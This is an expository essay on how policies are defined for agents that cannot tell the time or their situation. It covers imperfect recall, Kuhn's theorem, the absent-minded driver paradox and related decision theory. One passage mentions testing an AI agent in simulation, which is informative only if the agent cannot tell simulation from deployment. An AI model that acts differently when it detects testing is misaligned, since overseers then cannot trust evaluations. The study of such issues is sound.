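# How a policy is defined for an agent that cannot tell what time it is or which situation it is in

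## What a policy is and when it is well defined

A policy is a rule that determines what an agent does given the information it has. Game theorists usually call it a strategy, and engineers call it a controller. The agent can be a person, a thermostat, a chess program or a company.

A policy differs from a list of actions because an agent can follow a list only if it can tell how far down the list it is. A driver who keeps no count and to whom all junctions look alike cannot follow the plan "left at the first junction, right at the second", even if someone with a map can see that it leads home. Whatever rule the driver applies at one junction also applies at the other. Much of what follows concerns plans like this, which look possible from outside but which the agent cannot carry out.

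### What the agent has to go on

The textbook chapter *Agents and Environments* divides an agent into a body and a controller. The body has sensors, which turn light, sound or keystrokes into signals, and actuators, which turn the controller's commands into actions such as steering. An observation is what the sensors deliver at one moment. The agent's history at time t is every observation it received up to and including t and every command it issued before t.

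An agent has access only to its current observation and whatever it has stored, so, as the chapter points out, it cannot directly run a policy defined as a function from histories to actions. Suppose a household program should buy toilet paper when the price falls below 90% of the average over the last 20 days. The program can follow that rule if it keeps the last 20 prices. If it keeps only a running estimate of the average, it will follow a slightly different rule and sometimes buy on different days.

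So the input to a policy has to be the agent state, which consists of the agent's current observation and its stored information, because the agent has nothing else to use when choosing its action. A policy assigns each agent state either an action or a probability for each action. The sensors, actuators and memory are fixed, and only the policy can be chosen.

### The condition

Suppose someone proposes a schedule f, where f(t) is the action for time t, and let s(t) be the agent state at time t when the agent's actions follow that schedule. The schedule is a policy for this agent only if

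f(t) = f(t') whenever s(t) = s(t').

This follows because a deterministic policy is a function of the agent state, and a function returns only one value for each input. The converse also holds for a single predictable run (one complete course of events from start to finish). If the schedule passes the test, assigning each state the action that the schedule lists for it defines a policy.

The same condition applies to contexts as well as times. If the agent state is the same in two contexts, such as two rooms, two opponents or two ways a coin might have landed, the policy's output is the same too. Game theorists express this with information sets. They draw a game as a tree whose branching points are decisions, and an information set is a set of decision points that the player cannot tell apart. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997)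 defines a strategy as assigning the same action to every point in an information set. It also requires the same actions to be available at each of those points, since otherwise the player could tell them apart by the available actions.

If a policy randomises, the condition requires the agent to give each action the same probability at both points, but the actions it draws may differ.

### Forgetting, and not knowing the time

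A clock here means any feature of the agent state that differs between time steps and so reveals the time. Examples are a watch in view of the camera and a draining battery whose level the agent can read. *Agents and Environments* gives the example of a program counter, a stored number that marks the agent's position in a fixed sequence of instructions. An agent with a clock can have a list of time-indexed sub-policies, with a separate rule for each step. If nothing in the agent state changes between steps, the agent must use a stationary policy, which applies the same rule every time. A system in which the agents always know the time is synchronous, a property Joseph Halpern defines formally.

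Piccione and Rubinstein define a player's experience at a decision point as the sequence of information sets the player has met and actions the player has taken, ending with the present information set. A player has perfect recall if the experience is the same at any two points in the same information set. Otherwise the player has imperfect recall, meaning the player loses information they once had. Absentmindedness is a special case of imperfect recall in which two points in one information set lie on the same run, so the player can pass through the set twice without knowing it.

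An agent can lack a clock without forgetting anything. Suppose a coin flip decides whether a robot wakes at nine or at ten, its sensors give the same reading either way, and it presses one button. "Left button at nine, right button at ten" is not a policy for this robot because it cannot tell the two times apart. It has forgotten nothing, since it never had information about the time. An agent can also know the time but forget something else. For example, if an agent sees a playing card at step 1 and only a display reading "step 2" at step 2, it knows the time but has forgotten the card.

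Perfect recall does guarantee that a player knows how many times it has acted, because two points with the same experience come after the same number of the player's own moves. The player may not know how much else has happened in between. Ritzberger's 1999 analysis also links perfect recall to time. According to Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger, in *Characterizations of Perfect Recall*, that analysis splits the property into three independent parts: players never forget what they did, they never forget what they knew, and past, present and future have an unambiguous meaning for each player.

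In a two-player game, it can be impossible to keep the players from using the time to tell which situation they are in. *Timeability of Extensive-Form Games* (Jakobsen, Sørensen and Conitzer, 2015) describes a game in which a coin decides who goes first, and each player in turn guesses whether she was the first. A correct guess scores 1. Each player moves once, so recall is perfect. Neither can tell whether she is first, so each expects 1/2 whatever she guesses. But if an organiser tosses the coin at noon, asks one player a minute later and the other a minute after that, and lets both wear watches, each guesses right every time. Each then expects 1 instead of 1/2, so this is a different game.

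No fixed timetable repairs this. To leak nothing, it would have to give each player a single time at which she always moves, and player 1 would then have to move both before and after player 2. Jakobsen and colleagues prove a general test. Shrink every information set to a dot and keep the arrows of the game tree between the dots: a timetable that leaks nothing exists exactly when the arrows never form a loop. (Absentmindedness always makes a loop, since a run leads from the information set back to itself.)

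Random timing helps a good deal. If the organiser draws a random whole number i between 1 and N-1 and asks the players at times i and i+1, only a player whose turn comes at time 1 or time N learns anything from the time. Both stay ignorant with probability (N-3)/(N-1), which is 97/99 for N = 100. Jakobsen and colleagues show that such an approximation exists for every game, but that for some games the time it takes grows as a tower of exponentials, so nobody with a sense of time can play them in practice.

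### A, then B

The smallest problem in which a single agent does worse without a clock has two steps. At each step the agent can do A or B, and its sensors give the same reading both times. It gets 1 if it does A and then B, and 0 otherwise. The payoff arrives only at the end, so it gives the agent no information before then.

With a clock, the agent does A at step 1 and B at step 2, and gets a reward of 1. A single stored bit can serve as the clock if it starts at 0 and switches to 1 after the first action.

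If the agent has no clock and nothing else that changes between the two steps, the agent state is the same at both, so the schedule f(1) = A, f(2) = B fails the condition. Only two deterministic policies remain, "always A" and "always B", which produce the runs AA and BB, each with a payoff of 0.

The agent could also toss a coin before it starts and take the selected action at both steps. If the coin selects A with probability p, the run is AA with probability p and BB with probability 1-p. The payoff is still 0 for every p, because the toss only chooses between two policies that each have a payoff of 0.

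A fresh coin at each step does better. The two tosses are independent, so the four possible runs have these probabilities:

- AA: p^2
- AB: p(1-p)
- BA: (1-p)p
- BB: (1-p)^2

Only AB has a nonzero payoff, so the policy's ex ante value, meaning its expected payoff before the game starts, is p(1-p). This equals 1/4 - (p - 1/2)^2, so its maximum is 1/4, reached with a fair coin. The agent still meets the condition because it uses the same odds at both steps, and with a fair coin it draws A and then B a quarter of the time. *A Bridge between Polynomial Optimization and Games with Imperfect Recall* (Gimbert, Paul and Srivathsan, 2020) uses a game with the same values as its first example, where every deterministic strategy gets 0 and random ones can get the maximum of x(1-x).

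An agent with memory does not necessarily have a clock, either. For example, it might store one bit that starts as 0 or 1 with equal probability and flips after each action. Both values are equally likely at both steps, so the agent learns nothing from the bit about which step it is at. The rule "A on 0, B on 1" still produces AB in half of all runs and BA in the other half, so it is worth 1/2, compared with 1/4 for the coins and 1 for a clock.

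### One toss or many: Kuhn's theorem

By the early 1950s, game theorists had names for the two ways of tossing. *Behavior Strategies in Finite Games* (Thompson, 1952), a RAND Corporation memorandum, sets out the distinction drawn by the mathematician Harold Kuhn. In a mixed strategy, the player picks a complete plan at random before play begins, while in a behaviour strategy the player randomises at each move, with one set of odds for each information set. Where a run can reach the same information set twice, Piccione and Rubinstein assume that the player makes an independent draw on each visit.

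By Kuhn's theorem (1953), a player with perfect recall can replace any mixed strategy with a behaviour strategy without changing the probability of any outcome, whatever the other players do.

To construct the equivalent behaviour strategy at a given information set, we keep only the plans in the mixture that could have brought the player there. The player then takes each action with probability equal to the share of the remaining probability that belongs to plans choosing it. This works because, under perfect recall, the player's own past is the same at every point in the set, so the same plans remain at every point. If the agent in the A-then-B problem remembers its first action, for example, the strategy equivalent to the advance toss between AA and BB is to toss at step 1 and repeat the chosen action at step 2.

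Thompson proved that perfect recall is also necessary for the conversion to work for all payoffs. Foo and Schipper (2025) extended the theorem to games in which players may be unaware of some actions until play begins, so they can choose only part of a strategy in advance.

Without perfect recall, either method of tossing can do better than the other. In *Backward Induction in Games without Perfect Recall*, Hillas and Kvasov adapt a game of Kuhn's in which the single advance toss does better. In this two-player zero-sum game, chance picks one player, who either drops out, paying the opponent 1, or goes in. If that player goes in, player 1 must choose S or D without knowing who went in. If player 1 went in, S gains player 1 a payoff of 2. If player 2 went in, S loses player 1 the same amount. D reverses these payoffs.

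Player 1 therefore wants to combine going in with S, and dropping out with D. The best mixed strategy uses one weighted toss before play to choose the first combination with probability 1/4 and the second with probability 3/4, which guarantees an average payoff of 3/8. Suppose instead that player 1 draws separately at each information set, going in with probability x and choosing S with probability y. The expected payoff is (1-x)(1/2 - 2y) against an opponent who always goes in, and x(2y - 1/2) against one who always drops out. These can never both be positive, so separate draws guarantee 0 at best. The single toss does better because it makes the later choice match the earlier one.

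In the A-then-B problem, fresh tosses have the advantage instead, with an expected payoff of up to 1/4 compared with 0 for the advance toss. This is possible only because the agent is absentminded, as Piccione and Rubinstein prove, crediting the result to the mathematician John Isbell. If no run meets an information set twice, a lone agent's expected payoff is a weighted sum of the probabilities it uses at that set. Moving all the probability to the action with the largest weight then does not lower the payoff, and repeating this for each set yields a deterministic strategy at least as good as the random one.

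The argument fails when a run can pass through the information set twice, because the probabilities then multiply, as in p(1-p). For the other half of the proof, Piccione and Rubinstein take any decision problem with absentmindedness, pick a run that contains two different actions at the same information set, and assign a payoff of 1 to that run and 0 to every other run. No deterministic strategy can produce the chosen run, but any behaviour strategy that gives every action a positive probability will sometimes produce it.

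### Runs that meet an information set twice

Kuhn's definition of a game excludes this case because, as Hillas and Kvasov recount, it requires that a run pass through each information set at most once. The A-then-B problem without a clock is therefore not a game under his definition. Isbell dropped the requirement in 1957, calling games that satisfy it linear and the wider class nonlinear. Hillas and Kvasov also credit Isbell with the formal proof that every behaviour strategy in a linear game has an equivalent mixed strategy, though Thompson's memorandum had already attributed such a theorem, for Kuhn's kind of game, to a researcher named Dalkey. Piccione and Rubinstein later introduced the term "absentmindedness" and made the nonlinear case famous with their example of a driver who cannot tell one motorway exit from the next.

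Isbell interpreted the wider class in a way that doesn't require anyone to be forgetful. The player is an organisation whose agents share the same interests and act on different occasions. Headquarters gives them all the same instructions, either because it has to keep the instructions simple or because the agents cannot communicate well. An information set is a group of occasions covered by one instruction. Piccione and Rubinstein mostly consider a single decision maker, so they have to forbid external memory aids. A driver who can tie a knot in a handkerchief at each exit has different information sets and faces a different problem.

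Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger think Kuhn was right to exclude such cases. In their framework, an information set lists the complete runs that the player still regards as possible. If one of those runs passed through two rival choices at the same information set, the player could rule it out by declining one of them. They ask why anyone should regard a run as possible if she can prevent it. They add that a game without perfect recall does not properly capture rational behaviour.

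This is a fair complaint if information sets are meant to describe the beliefs of an ideal reasoner. It applies much less to a machine whose memory holds the same contents at two different steps. Such machines are easy to build, and any rule installed in one will run at both steps, whether or not we would call the result rational. There can also be good reasons to build them. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, give the example of testing an AI agent in simulation before release. The test is informative only if the agent cannot tell simulation from deployment, which requires it to forget whether it has been through a simulation before.

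## The absent-minded driver

The agent in the A-then-B problem can follow its best available policy, tossing a fair coin at each step, without knowing the time. But an agent that can think may also reconsider its policy partway through, without knowing which step it is at. Piccione and Rubinstein's best-known example concerns this possibility, and economists and philosophers have disagreed about the example since 1997.

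A driver is sitting in a bar, planning her trip home. To get home, she has to leave the motorway at the second exit, which is worth 4 to her. The first exit leads into a disastrous area, worth 0. If she passes both exits, she cannot turn back and spends the night at a motel, worth 1. The exits look alike, and at the second she will not remember passing the first. She knows all this in advance.

Both exits belong to one information set, so she cannot carry out the plan "continue, then exit". Her policy is a single number p, the probability that she continues when she sees an exit. The table shows where she ends up, with a count for 900 trips at p = 2/3.

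| Outcome | Probability | Trips out of 900 | Exits she reaches | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disastrous area | 1-p | 300 | 1 | 0 |
| Home | p(1-p) | 200 | 2 | 4 |
| Motel | p^2 | 400 | 2 | 1 |

The ex ante value of continuing with probability p at each intersection is 4p(1-p) + p^2 = 4p - 3p^2. Its slope is 4 - 6p, so the best p is 2/3, with a value of 4/3. The value is 0 for always exiting, 1 for always continuing, and 5/4 for tossing a fair coin at each intersection.

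### Thinking again at an exit

If the driver has no coins, her best plan is to continue at every exit and sleep at the motel. This plan takes her past both exits on every trip, so when she reaches one, she gives each a probability of 1/2. Exiting now would give her 0 or 4 with equal probability, an average of 2, while continuing would give her 1. She therefore wants to change her plan, although her preferences are the same as before and she knew in the bar that she would reach an exit. But if she then reflects that she would have exited at any earlier exit for the same reason, she concludes that she must be at the first one, where she ought to continue. That returns her to her original plan, and the argument for exiting applies again.

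Letting the driver randomize does not remove the difficulty. A driver who continues past each exit with probability p = 2/3 reaches the first exit 900 times in 900 trips and the second about 600 times. If she counts every visit equally, her probability of being at the first exit is 900/1500, or 3/5. For any p, it is 1/(1+p). Piccione and Rubinstein call a belief consistent with a policy when it matches these long-run proportions.

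Now let her choose a new probability q for the rest of the trip. If she is at the first exit, q applies at both exits and is worth 4q - 3q^2. If she is at the second, it is worth 4(1-q) + q = 4 - 3q. With her belief held at 3/5 and 2/5, the average is

(3/5)(4q - 3q^2) + (2/5)(4 - 3q) = (8 + 6q - 9q^2)/5.

This is largest at q = 1/3, where it equals 9/5, compared with 8/5 if she keeps to 2/3. So by a calculation that looks sound, the driver should drop the plan she chose in the bar by an equally sound calculation. But if she reasons this way at every exit, she continues with probability 1/3 each time, and her average payoff falls from 4/3 to 1.

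Piccione and Rubinstein call a policy time consistent if the agent never reaches an information set where another policy for the remainder would have a higher expected payoff, given a belief consistent with the original policy. With perfect recall, the time-consistent policies are exactly the optimal ones, but for the absent-minded driver no policy is both. A driver who has been continuing with probability p believes she is at the first intersection with probability 1/(1+p), and her best new probability of continuing is (4 - 3p)/6. This equals p only when p = 4/9, so the only time-consistent policy is to exit with probability 5/9. Its ex ante value is 32/27, or about 1.19.

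The conflict can also arise without coins. In another of their examples, the decision maker meets one information set twice and then a second one once, choosing L or R each time. Choosing L all three times pays 1, L followed by R and R pays 3, and anything else pays 0. The best policy is always to choose L. But someone at the first information set who thinks this is equally likely to be her first or second visit would rather switch to R for the rest of the run. Switching pays 3 if this is her second visit and 0 if it is her first, so its expected payoff is 1.5, compared with 1 for continuing to choose L.

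### Changing one decision or two

Aumann, Hart and Perry, in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, reject the re-planning calculation's assumption that the driver at the first exit also settles what she will do at the second. In their view, she can determine her action only at the exit where she is. She knows she will reason the same way at the other exit, but this doesn't let her control the decision there. She should therefore take the probability she uses at the other exit as given, and ask whether her present action is best.

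If she expects to continue with probability 2/3 at the other exit, she assigns probability 3/5 to being at the first exit and 2/5 to being at the second.

- If she exits now, she gets 0 at the first exit and 4 at the second, an average of (2/5)(4) = 1.6.
- If she continues now, she gets 1 at the second exit. At the first she goes on to the second, where she exits with probability 1/3 and continues with probability 2/3, which is worth (1/3)(4) + (2/3)(1) = 2. The average is (3/5)(2) + (2/5)(1) = 1.6.

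Both actions are worth the same, so she has no reason to depart from 2/3. This is true of no other p. If she expects to continue at the other exit with a probability below 2/3, she does better to continue for certain at this one, and if she expects a probability above 2/3, she does better to exit for certain.

A driver who weights the two exits by how often she visits them agrees with the plan made in the bar because she solves the same equation as the planner. Suppose we could raise the probability of continuing, p, at only one exit. At the first exit, the ex ante value would rise at a rate of 4 - 3p, because the driver swaps the disastrous area for an arrival at the second exit. At the second, it would fall at a rate of 3p, because she reaches that exit with probability p and swaps home for the motel. The planner and the driver both set the total, 4 - 6p, to zero.

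Piccione and Rubinstein had already described this test, which they call the modified multiselves approach, and they thank Aumann and Roger Myerson for discussions that shaped it. It treats the driver as a series of selves, each of which takes the others' behaviour as fixed. Piccione and Rubinstein prove that every ex ante optimal policy passes the test. Aumann and colleagues go further and conclude that no paradox remains, since the considerations in the bar and on the road differ but do not conflict. Board, in *The Not-So-Absent-Minded Driver*, constructs a counterexample to Piccione and Rubinstein's result, but only by dropping the assumption that each decision point belongs to exactly one information set. That assumption fails, for example, for a driver who would recognise the first exit if she were there, but who at the second cannot tell which exit it is.

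Gilboa (1997), in *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox*, reaches the same answer by replacing the driver with two people who receive the same payoff. Chance picks one of them to face the first exit. If that person continues, the other faces the second. Neither acts twice, so neither is absent-minded, and the belief 1/(1+p) is an ordinary conditional probability. The game has only one equilibrium in which both continue with the same probability, which is 2/3.

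The two-person game has another equilibrium, in which one person always exits and the other always continues. Half the time the one who exits acts first and they get 0, and half the time they get home and receive 4, for an average of 2. A single driver with the same agent state at both exits cannot divide the roles this way. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, use this difference to argue against Gilboa's claim that the two-person game is the right way to model the problem. They doubt that anybody on a motorway would think of herself as two people, each equally likely to act first.

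Piccione and Rubinstein's objection to Aumann and colleagues is more serious. Aumann and colleagues consider it wizardry for the driver to control her action at an exit where she isn't. Piccione and Rubinstein reply that it is just as strange for her to treat a change of mind as a single event that gives her no information about how she will behave in identical circumstances a few minutes later. They also defend the version without coins, which Aumann and colleagues find uninteresting. In that version, neither available policy passes the multiselves test. If the driver expects to continue at the other exit, exiting now is worth 2 and continuing is worth 1. If she expects to exit at the other exit, she must be at the first one, and continuing is worth 4.

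Joseph Halpern proposed keeping the re-planning but changing the belief. In his account, the driver reconsiders only on her first visit to the information set, so she can be sure that she is at the first exit. Her re-planning calculation is then the same as the one she made in the bar and gives 2/3 again. Piccione and Rubinstein find the assumption hard to justify. A driver who wants to change the plan might infer that she is at the first exit, since she would have changed it at the first opportunity, but then a driver who reviews the plan and is content with it should learn something from that too.

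### When a new plan can bind the second exit

Whether the driver controls one decision or two depends partly on how her mind or her car works. Piccione and Rubinstein illustrate this with two officers. One can see the battlefield but cannot describe the enemy's position to the other, who commands the artillery. The first officer can still send the order to fire. Similarly, a person may be unable to memorise a long report but still remember the decision she based on it. A model that lists only the information sets does not specify which instructions can be passed on.

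They make the same point about the driver with a program that she runs at each exit. It calculates the probability of continuing and then prompts her to type Y or N. If she types Y, the program acts on its result. If she types N, she erases it and installs another program, which uses a different probability at this exit and any later one without prompting her. Suppose the original program uses 2/3, the replacement uses 1/3, and she expects to type Y on every other occasion. Her expected payoff is then 9/5 if she types N now and 8/5 if she types Y, as in the re-planning calculation. Piccione and Rubinstein take this as further evidence that the standard model is ambiguous.

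There is a simpler explanation for this variant, which is that the N key changes the problem. Once the driver has typed N, the car holds a different program, and this stored difference affects what happens at the second exit. Let r be the probability that she types N when asked. With probability r she types it at the first exit and her trip is worth 1. Otherwise she reaches the second exit with probability 2/3, where Y is worth 2 and N is worth 3. The ex ante value is

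r + (1-r)(2/3)(2 + r) = 4/3 + r/3 - (2/3)r^2.

The best r is 1/4, with a value of 11/8, slightly above the 4/3 she can get without the key. So if the driver knows about the key, she should plan in the bar to press it a quarter of the time. Y and N are then each worth 5/3 to her when the question appears, so she has no reason to depart from this plan either. If she presses N every time, she is back to an average of 1. The 9/5 figure was correct for a single unexpected press of a key that binds her later choices, but she has no such key in the original story.

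### Which beliefs go with which decision theory

The disagreement over what the driver controls is part of a wider philosophical dispute between causal and evidential decision theory. Causal decision theory values an act by what it causes, while evidential decision theory values it by what the agent should expect on learning that she is doing it. The standard example where they differ is Newcomb's problem, in which someone has predicted the agent's choice. The LessWrong entry *absent minded driver dilemma* points out that the driver's two decisions are correlated without any predictor, because her memory is imperfect.

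An evidential theorist says that if the driver chooses p at one exit, she should expect to choose p at the other as well. A causal theorist answers that her choice at one exit does not cause her choice at the other, so she should hold the other choice fixed. Schwarz (2015), in *Lost memories and useless coins*, notes that neither Piccione and Rubinstein nor Aumann and colleagues mention the connection to these theories, although each side had in effect picked one of them.

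Both theories also require a belief about which exit the driver is at, which can be formed in two ways. Frequency-weighted beliefs count every visit equally, as above. The alternative counts every trip equally and splits a trip's weight between its visits. At p = 2/3, the 300 trips with one visit add 300 to the first exit's weight, and the 600 trips with two visits add 300 to each exit's, so the first exit gets 600/900, or 2/3. In general, it gets 1 - p/2. Piccione and Rubinstein define both rules and do not choose between them. Philosophers call people who hold the first kind of belief thirders and those who hold the second halfers, after their answers to the Sleeping Beauty problem. A later section on that problem covers the dispute.

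This gives four combinations:

| | Causal theory | Evidential theory |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency-weighted (thirder) | 2/3 | about 0.53 |
| Halfer | no stable p | 2/3 |

The top left entry is the calculation of Aumann and colleagues. For the top right, the driver values p on the assumption that she uses it at both exits, and her belief changes with p as well, to 1/(1+p) for the first exit and p/(1+p) for the second. The value is

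[(4p - 3p^2) + p(4 - 3p)]/(1+p) = (8p - 6p^2)/(1+p).

The evidential driver's expected payoff is highest when p, her probability of continuing at an exit, satisfies 3p^2 + 6p - 4 = 0. This gives p = √(7/3) - 1, or about 0.53, and an expected payoff of about 1.67. Piccione and Rubinstein got 1/3 in the original paradox because they applied the new probability at both exits but kept the driver's belief that she is at the first exit at 3/5. Schwarz regards that as an oversight, because an evidential driver who chooses 1/3 should infer that she usually leaves at the first exit, and raise her probability of being there to 3/4.

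The formula measures the average payoff per visit to an exit. Among the 900 trips at p = 2/3, those that end at home or the motel bring a total of 1,200, and the driver sees two exits on each of them. Counting each payoff once for every visit gives 2,400 over 1,500 visits, or 1.6. But she collects each payoff only once. The average per visit is highest at p = 0.53, where she averages about 1.28 per trip instead of the 1.33 she gets at p = 2/3.

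Halfer beliefs remove the double counting by giving each trip its ordinary probability. An evidential driver who holds them therefore recovers the original expected payoff, 4p - 3p^2, and chooses p = 2/3. Schwarz (2008) works this out in *The Absentminded Driver* and concludes that the paradox arises only for thirders. The drawback is that a halfer who uses a coin that lands "continue" with probability p has to believe that, if she is at the first exit, it will land "continue" with probability only p/(2-p). For the 2/3 coin this is 1/2, even though she knows the coin's bias and has not yet tossed it.

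The last combination, causal decision theory with halfer beliefs, fails because there is no probability of continuing that the driver would choose if she expected to choose it. If she expects to continue with probability 2/3, exiting is worth (1/3)(4) = 4/3 and continuing is worth (2/3)(2) + (1/3)(1) = 5/3, so she wants to continue for certain. According to Schwarz's draft, she should continue for certain whenever she expects to continue with probability below about 0.74, and exit for certain when she expects a higher probability.

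A bet shows why the pairing works this way. In a variant Piccione and Rubinstein describe, a person is equally likely to meet an information set once or twice. On each visit she may accept a bet that pays her $1.10 if the run has one visit and costs her $1 if it has two. If she always accepts, she wins $1.10 or loses $2, an average loss of 45 cents.

- A causal halfer accepts, because (1/2)(1.10) - (1/2)(1) is 5 cents. Piccione and Rubinstein call this a sort of money pump.
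- An evidential halfer refuses. She knows that accepting now means accepting on both visits, so she counts the loss as $2 and gets the correct average.
- A causal thirder also refuses. She counts the loss as $1 but gives the two-visit run a probability of 2/3.
- An evidential thirder refuses too, but she counts the second visit both in her belief and in her loss. She would also refuse if the prize were $3, although always accepting that bet gains 50 cents on average.

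The second visit has to count once, either in the belief or in the valuation of the act.

*A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (Conitzer 2015) constructs a set of bets that an evidential decision theorist accepts one by one and that together guarantee her a loss, whether she is a halfer or a thirder. The argument uses a variant of Sleeping Beauty in which the agent's information at different decision points is symmetric but not identical. Halfer beliefs no longer protect her if her act is also evidence about what she does at those other points. So the bottom right entry is safe for the driver, who has exactly the same information at both exits, but we can't assume that it is safe elsewhere.

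The two entries of 2/3 also differ in whether the driver can rank her options. An evidential halfer can rank all of hers. She values a 2/3 coin at 4/3 and a fair coin at 5/4, so she knows how much more the better one is worth. A causal thirder who expects to use 2/3 at the other exit values every coin at 8/5. Schwarz objects in the draft that she then has no particular reason to pick the 2/3 coin, and that it is unclear how she could be so sure that she will pick it at the other exit. His 2015 article concludes that all four combinations lead to different solutions.

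Under evidential theory, a driver with no coin to flip should continue, because she compares reaching the motel with certain arrival in the disastrous area. Under causal theory, she goes back and forth, because each choice looks worse the more confident she is of making it. She may end up undecided, with a probability of continuing at which both options look equally good. According to a later review of Schwarz's analysis, this probability is 2/3 or 4/5, depending on whether she is certain that she makes the same choice at both exits.

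### Is seeing an exit news?

That review comes from *Rational updating at the crossroads* (Milano and Perea 2024), which objects to nearly all the solutions so far. In Leonard Savage's standard decision theory, the agent is uncertain between states of the world that exclude one another and do not depend on what she does. "I am at the first exit" and "I am at the second exit" satisfy neither condition. A driver who reaches the second exit has also been at the first, so the ex ante probabilities of reaching them add up to more than 1. Whether she reaches the second also depends on what she does at the first. Piccione and Rubinstein had already raised this dependence as a possible reason to give up maximising expected payoff at such an information set. Milano and Perea also find it unnatural to split the driver into selves that take each other's choices as fixed. The selves are the same person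 at two times, with the same powers of reasoning, so if one came to a different conclusion, the other probably would too.

Milano and Perea offer two models of their own. In the first, absentmindedness means failing to notice exits. The driver may miss the first exit, the second, both or neither, and she drives past any exit she misses, whatever she had planned. If she plans to leave, she gets home when she misses only the first exit, reaches the motel when she misses both, and otherwise ends up in the disastrous area. Let P1 be the probability of missing only the first and P12 that of missing both. Leaving is worth 4·P1 + P12, and continuing is worth 1. When she notices an exit, she can rule out having missed both, so leaving is now worth 4·P1/(1 - P12). This exceeds 1 exactly when 4·P1 + P12 does, so she never wants to change her plan. The model satisfies Savage's conditions, but Milano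 and Perea say that it reformulates the problem. In the original, the driver sees every exit but cannot tell which one it is.

Their second model keeps the original story. It combines each of the three destinations with two time periods to give six mutually exclusive possibilities, and splits the probability of each destination equally between the periods. When the driver sees an exit, she can rule out the possibility that she took the first exit earlier and is now in the disastrous area. The other five have a total probability of (1+p)/2. Dividing by this gives a probability of 1/(1+p) for the first exit, as before, and an expected payoff of (8p - 6p^2)/(1+p). This payoff is highest at about p = 0.53, so Milano and Perea recommend the answer in the top right of the table, although they deny that it depends on evidential theory.

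Milano and Perea think the driver's change of mind is reasonable because she has learned something. She always knew that she would see an exit, but until she sees one she cannot rule out the sixth possibility. If she then moves all of its probability to "first period, on the way to the disastrous area" instead of spreading it over the five remaining possibilities, she gets 2/3 again. Milano and Perea reject this way of updating, which amounts to holding halfer beliefs, because it exposes her to a Dutch strategy, a series of bets offered at different times that she accepts and that together guarantee a loss.

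For example, if the driver continues with probability 2/3, then in the bar she gives the same probability to avoiding the disastrous area. She accepts a bet that pays 1.90 if she avoids it and costs 2.20 if she doesn't. At each exit, someone offers her another bet, which costs 1 if she avoids the area and pays 2.10 if she doesn't. If her probability is still 2/3, this bet looks slightly favourable and she takes it. But if she avoids the area, she sees two exits and loses 1 at each, so she ends up 0.10 down in both cases. Milano and Perea prove that she is safe from a sure loss under every such scheme only if her odds of avoiding the area double when she sees an exit, here from 2:1 to 4:1, as they do with frequency-weighted beliefs.

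The proof supports the belief better than it supports the policy. When the driver values a bet at an exit, she counts only that bet, on the grounds that she has no control over her decision at the other exit. But when she values p, she counts the effect of using it at both exits. If she instead counted only the effect of p at the current exit, her belief would lead her to 2/3, as Aumann and colleagues say. A driver with halfer beliefs who counted the bets at both exits would see that she was about to take the bet twice and would turn it down.

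Milano and Perea accept that 2/3 is still the best choice for a driver who has to fix her policy in the bar. But if she will be free to choose on the road, they think she cannot rationally commit herself to 2/3, because she would regret it once she was there. They think she cannot rationally commit herself to 0.53 either, because it looks worse from the bar. Rabinowicz (2003), in *Remarks on the absentminded driver*, also allows her evaluation to change on the road, but thinks the danger that she will abandon her plan is only apparent. As Milano and Perea describe his argument, the driver realises at an exit that it may be the second, in which case it is too late to carry out a strategy for both exits, so her evaluations in the bar and on the road concern different questions.

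Anyone who could decide how the driver will reason at an exit, including the driver herself in the bar, would choose 2/3, because her trips then go better on average. This holds even if her situation changes when she sees an exit. Piccione and Rubinstein likewise call commitment to the ex ante optimal policy "obviously the normative rule of behavior", though they say in their reply that they are still confused about how to resolve the paradox.

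### Drivers in the laboratory

An experiment that puts people in the driver's place has to make them forget, but Huck and Müller (2000) argue in *Absent-minded drivers in the lab* that the standard methods of experimental economics can neither cause forgetting nor control for it. They instead tested Gilboa's two-person version, which requires no forgetting. When they repeatedly paired subjects with new partners at random, they found strong support for the symmetric equilibrium, in which each person continues with probability 2/3.

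The random pairing probably matters, because two people who keep meeting could settle into the other equilibrium, where one always exits and the other always continues, and earn 2 instead of 4/3. New partners have no way to agree on the roles. The result is good evidence about how strangers play Gilboa's game, but weak evidence about whether a forgetful person would stick to a plan, since each subject made her decision knowing that someone else would make the other one.

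Deck and Sarangi (2009), in *Inducing imperfect recall in the lab*, tried to make people forget their earlier choices in a version of the driver game. They used divided attention, which means giving subjects competing tasks to weaken their memory, and report that it worked on a substantial number of them. An experimenter who uses this method still has to find out who has forgotten, because a subject who remembers passing an exit knows they are past the first one and faces a much easier problem.

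*Imperfect recall and time inconsistencies* (Levati, Uhl and Zultan, 2013) tests the paradox experimentally. Such an experiment can show whether people depart from their plans once they are on the road, but not that the re-planning argument is right, since people also break plans for bad reasons.

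## Two copies that must choose differently

The absent-minded driver has trouble because her agent state is the same at both exits, but two copies of an agent can have trouble even when their agent states differ. The computer engineer Wei Dai gave the standard example on the forum LessWrong, in *Explicit Optimization of Global Strategy (Fixing a Bug in UDT1)*. An experimenter copies an agent, puts the copies in separate rooms, tells one "1" and the other "2", and asks each to choose A or B. If they choose different options, each gets $10. Otherwise, neither gets anything. Both copies know the rules, but they cannot communicate.

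Suppose first that the experimenter leaves out the numbers. The copies then have the same agent state, so their policy is a single probability p of choosing A. They choose differently with probability 2p(1-p), which is at most 1/2. The best shared policy is therefore to toss a fair coin, which earns each copy $5 on average. This is the A-then-B problem, except that both AB and BA pay.

With the numbers, the policy has two parts. Let x be the probability of choosing A on hearing "1", and y the probability of choosing A on hearing "2". Each copy earns on average

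10x(1-y) + 10(1-x)y.

The policy "1 gives A, 2 gives B" has x = 1 and y = 0 and earns each copy $10 every time. The copies' numbers help only because they give the copies different agent states, as a clock does for one agent at two different times. They carry no information about which option is better.

Labels are also useful in larger groups. Suppose ten people in separate rooms each say yes or no, and a charity gets $1,000 for every yes unless all ten say yes, in which case it gets nothing. If they share one probability p of saying yes, the charity's expected payment is 10,000(p - p^10) dollars. The best p is about 0.774, which gives an expected payment of about $6,970. If the rooms are numbered, the person in room ten can say no while the others say yes, and the charity gets $9,000.

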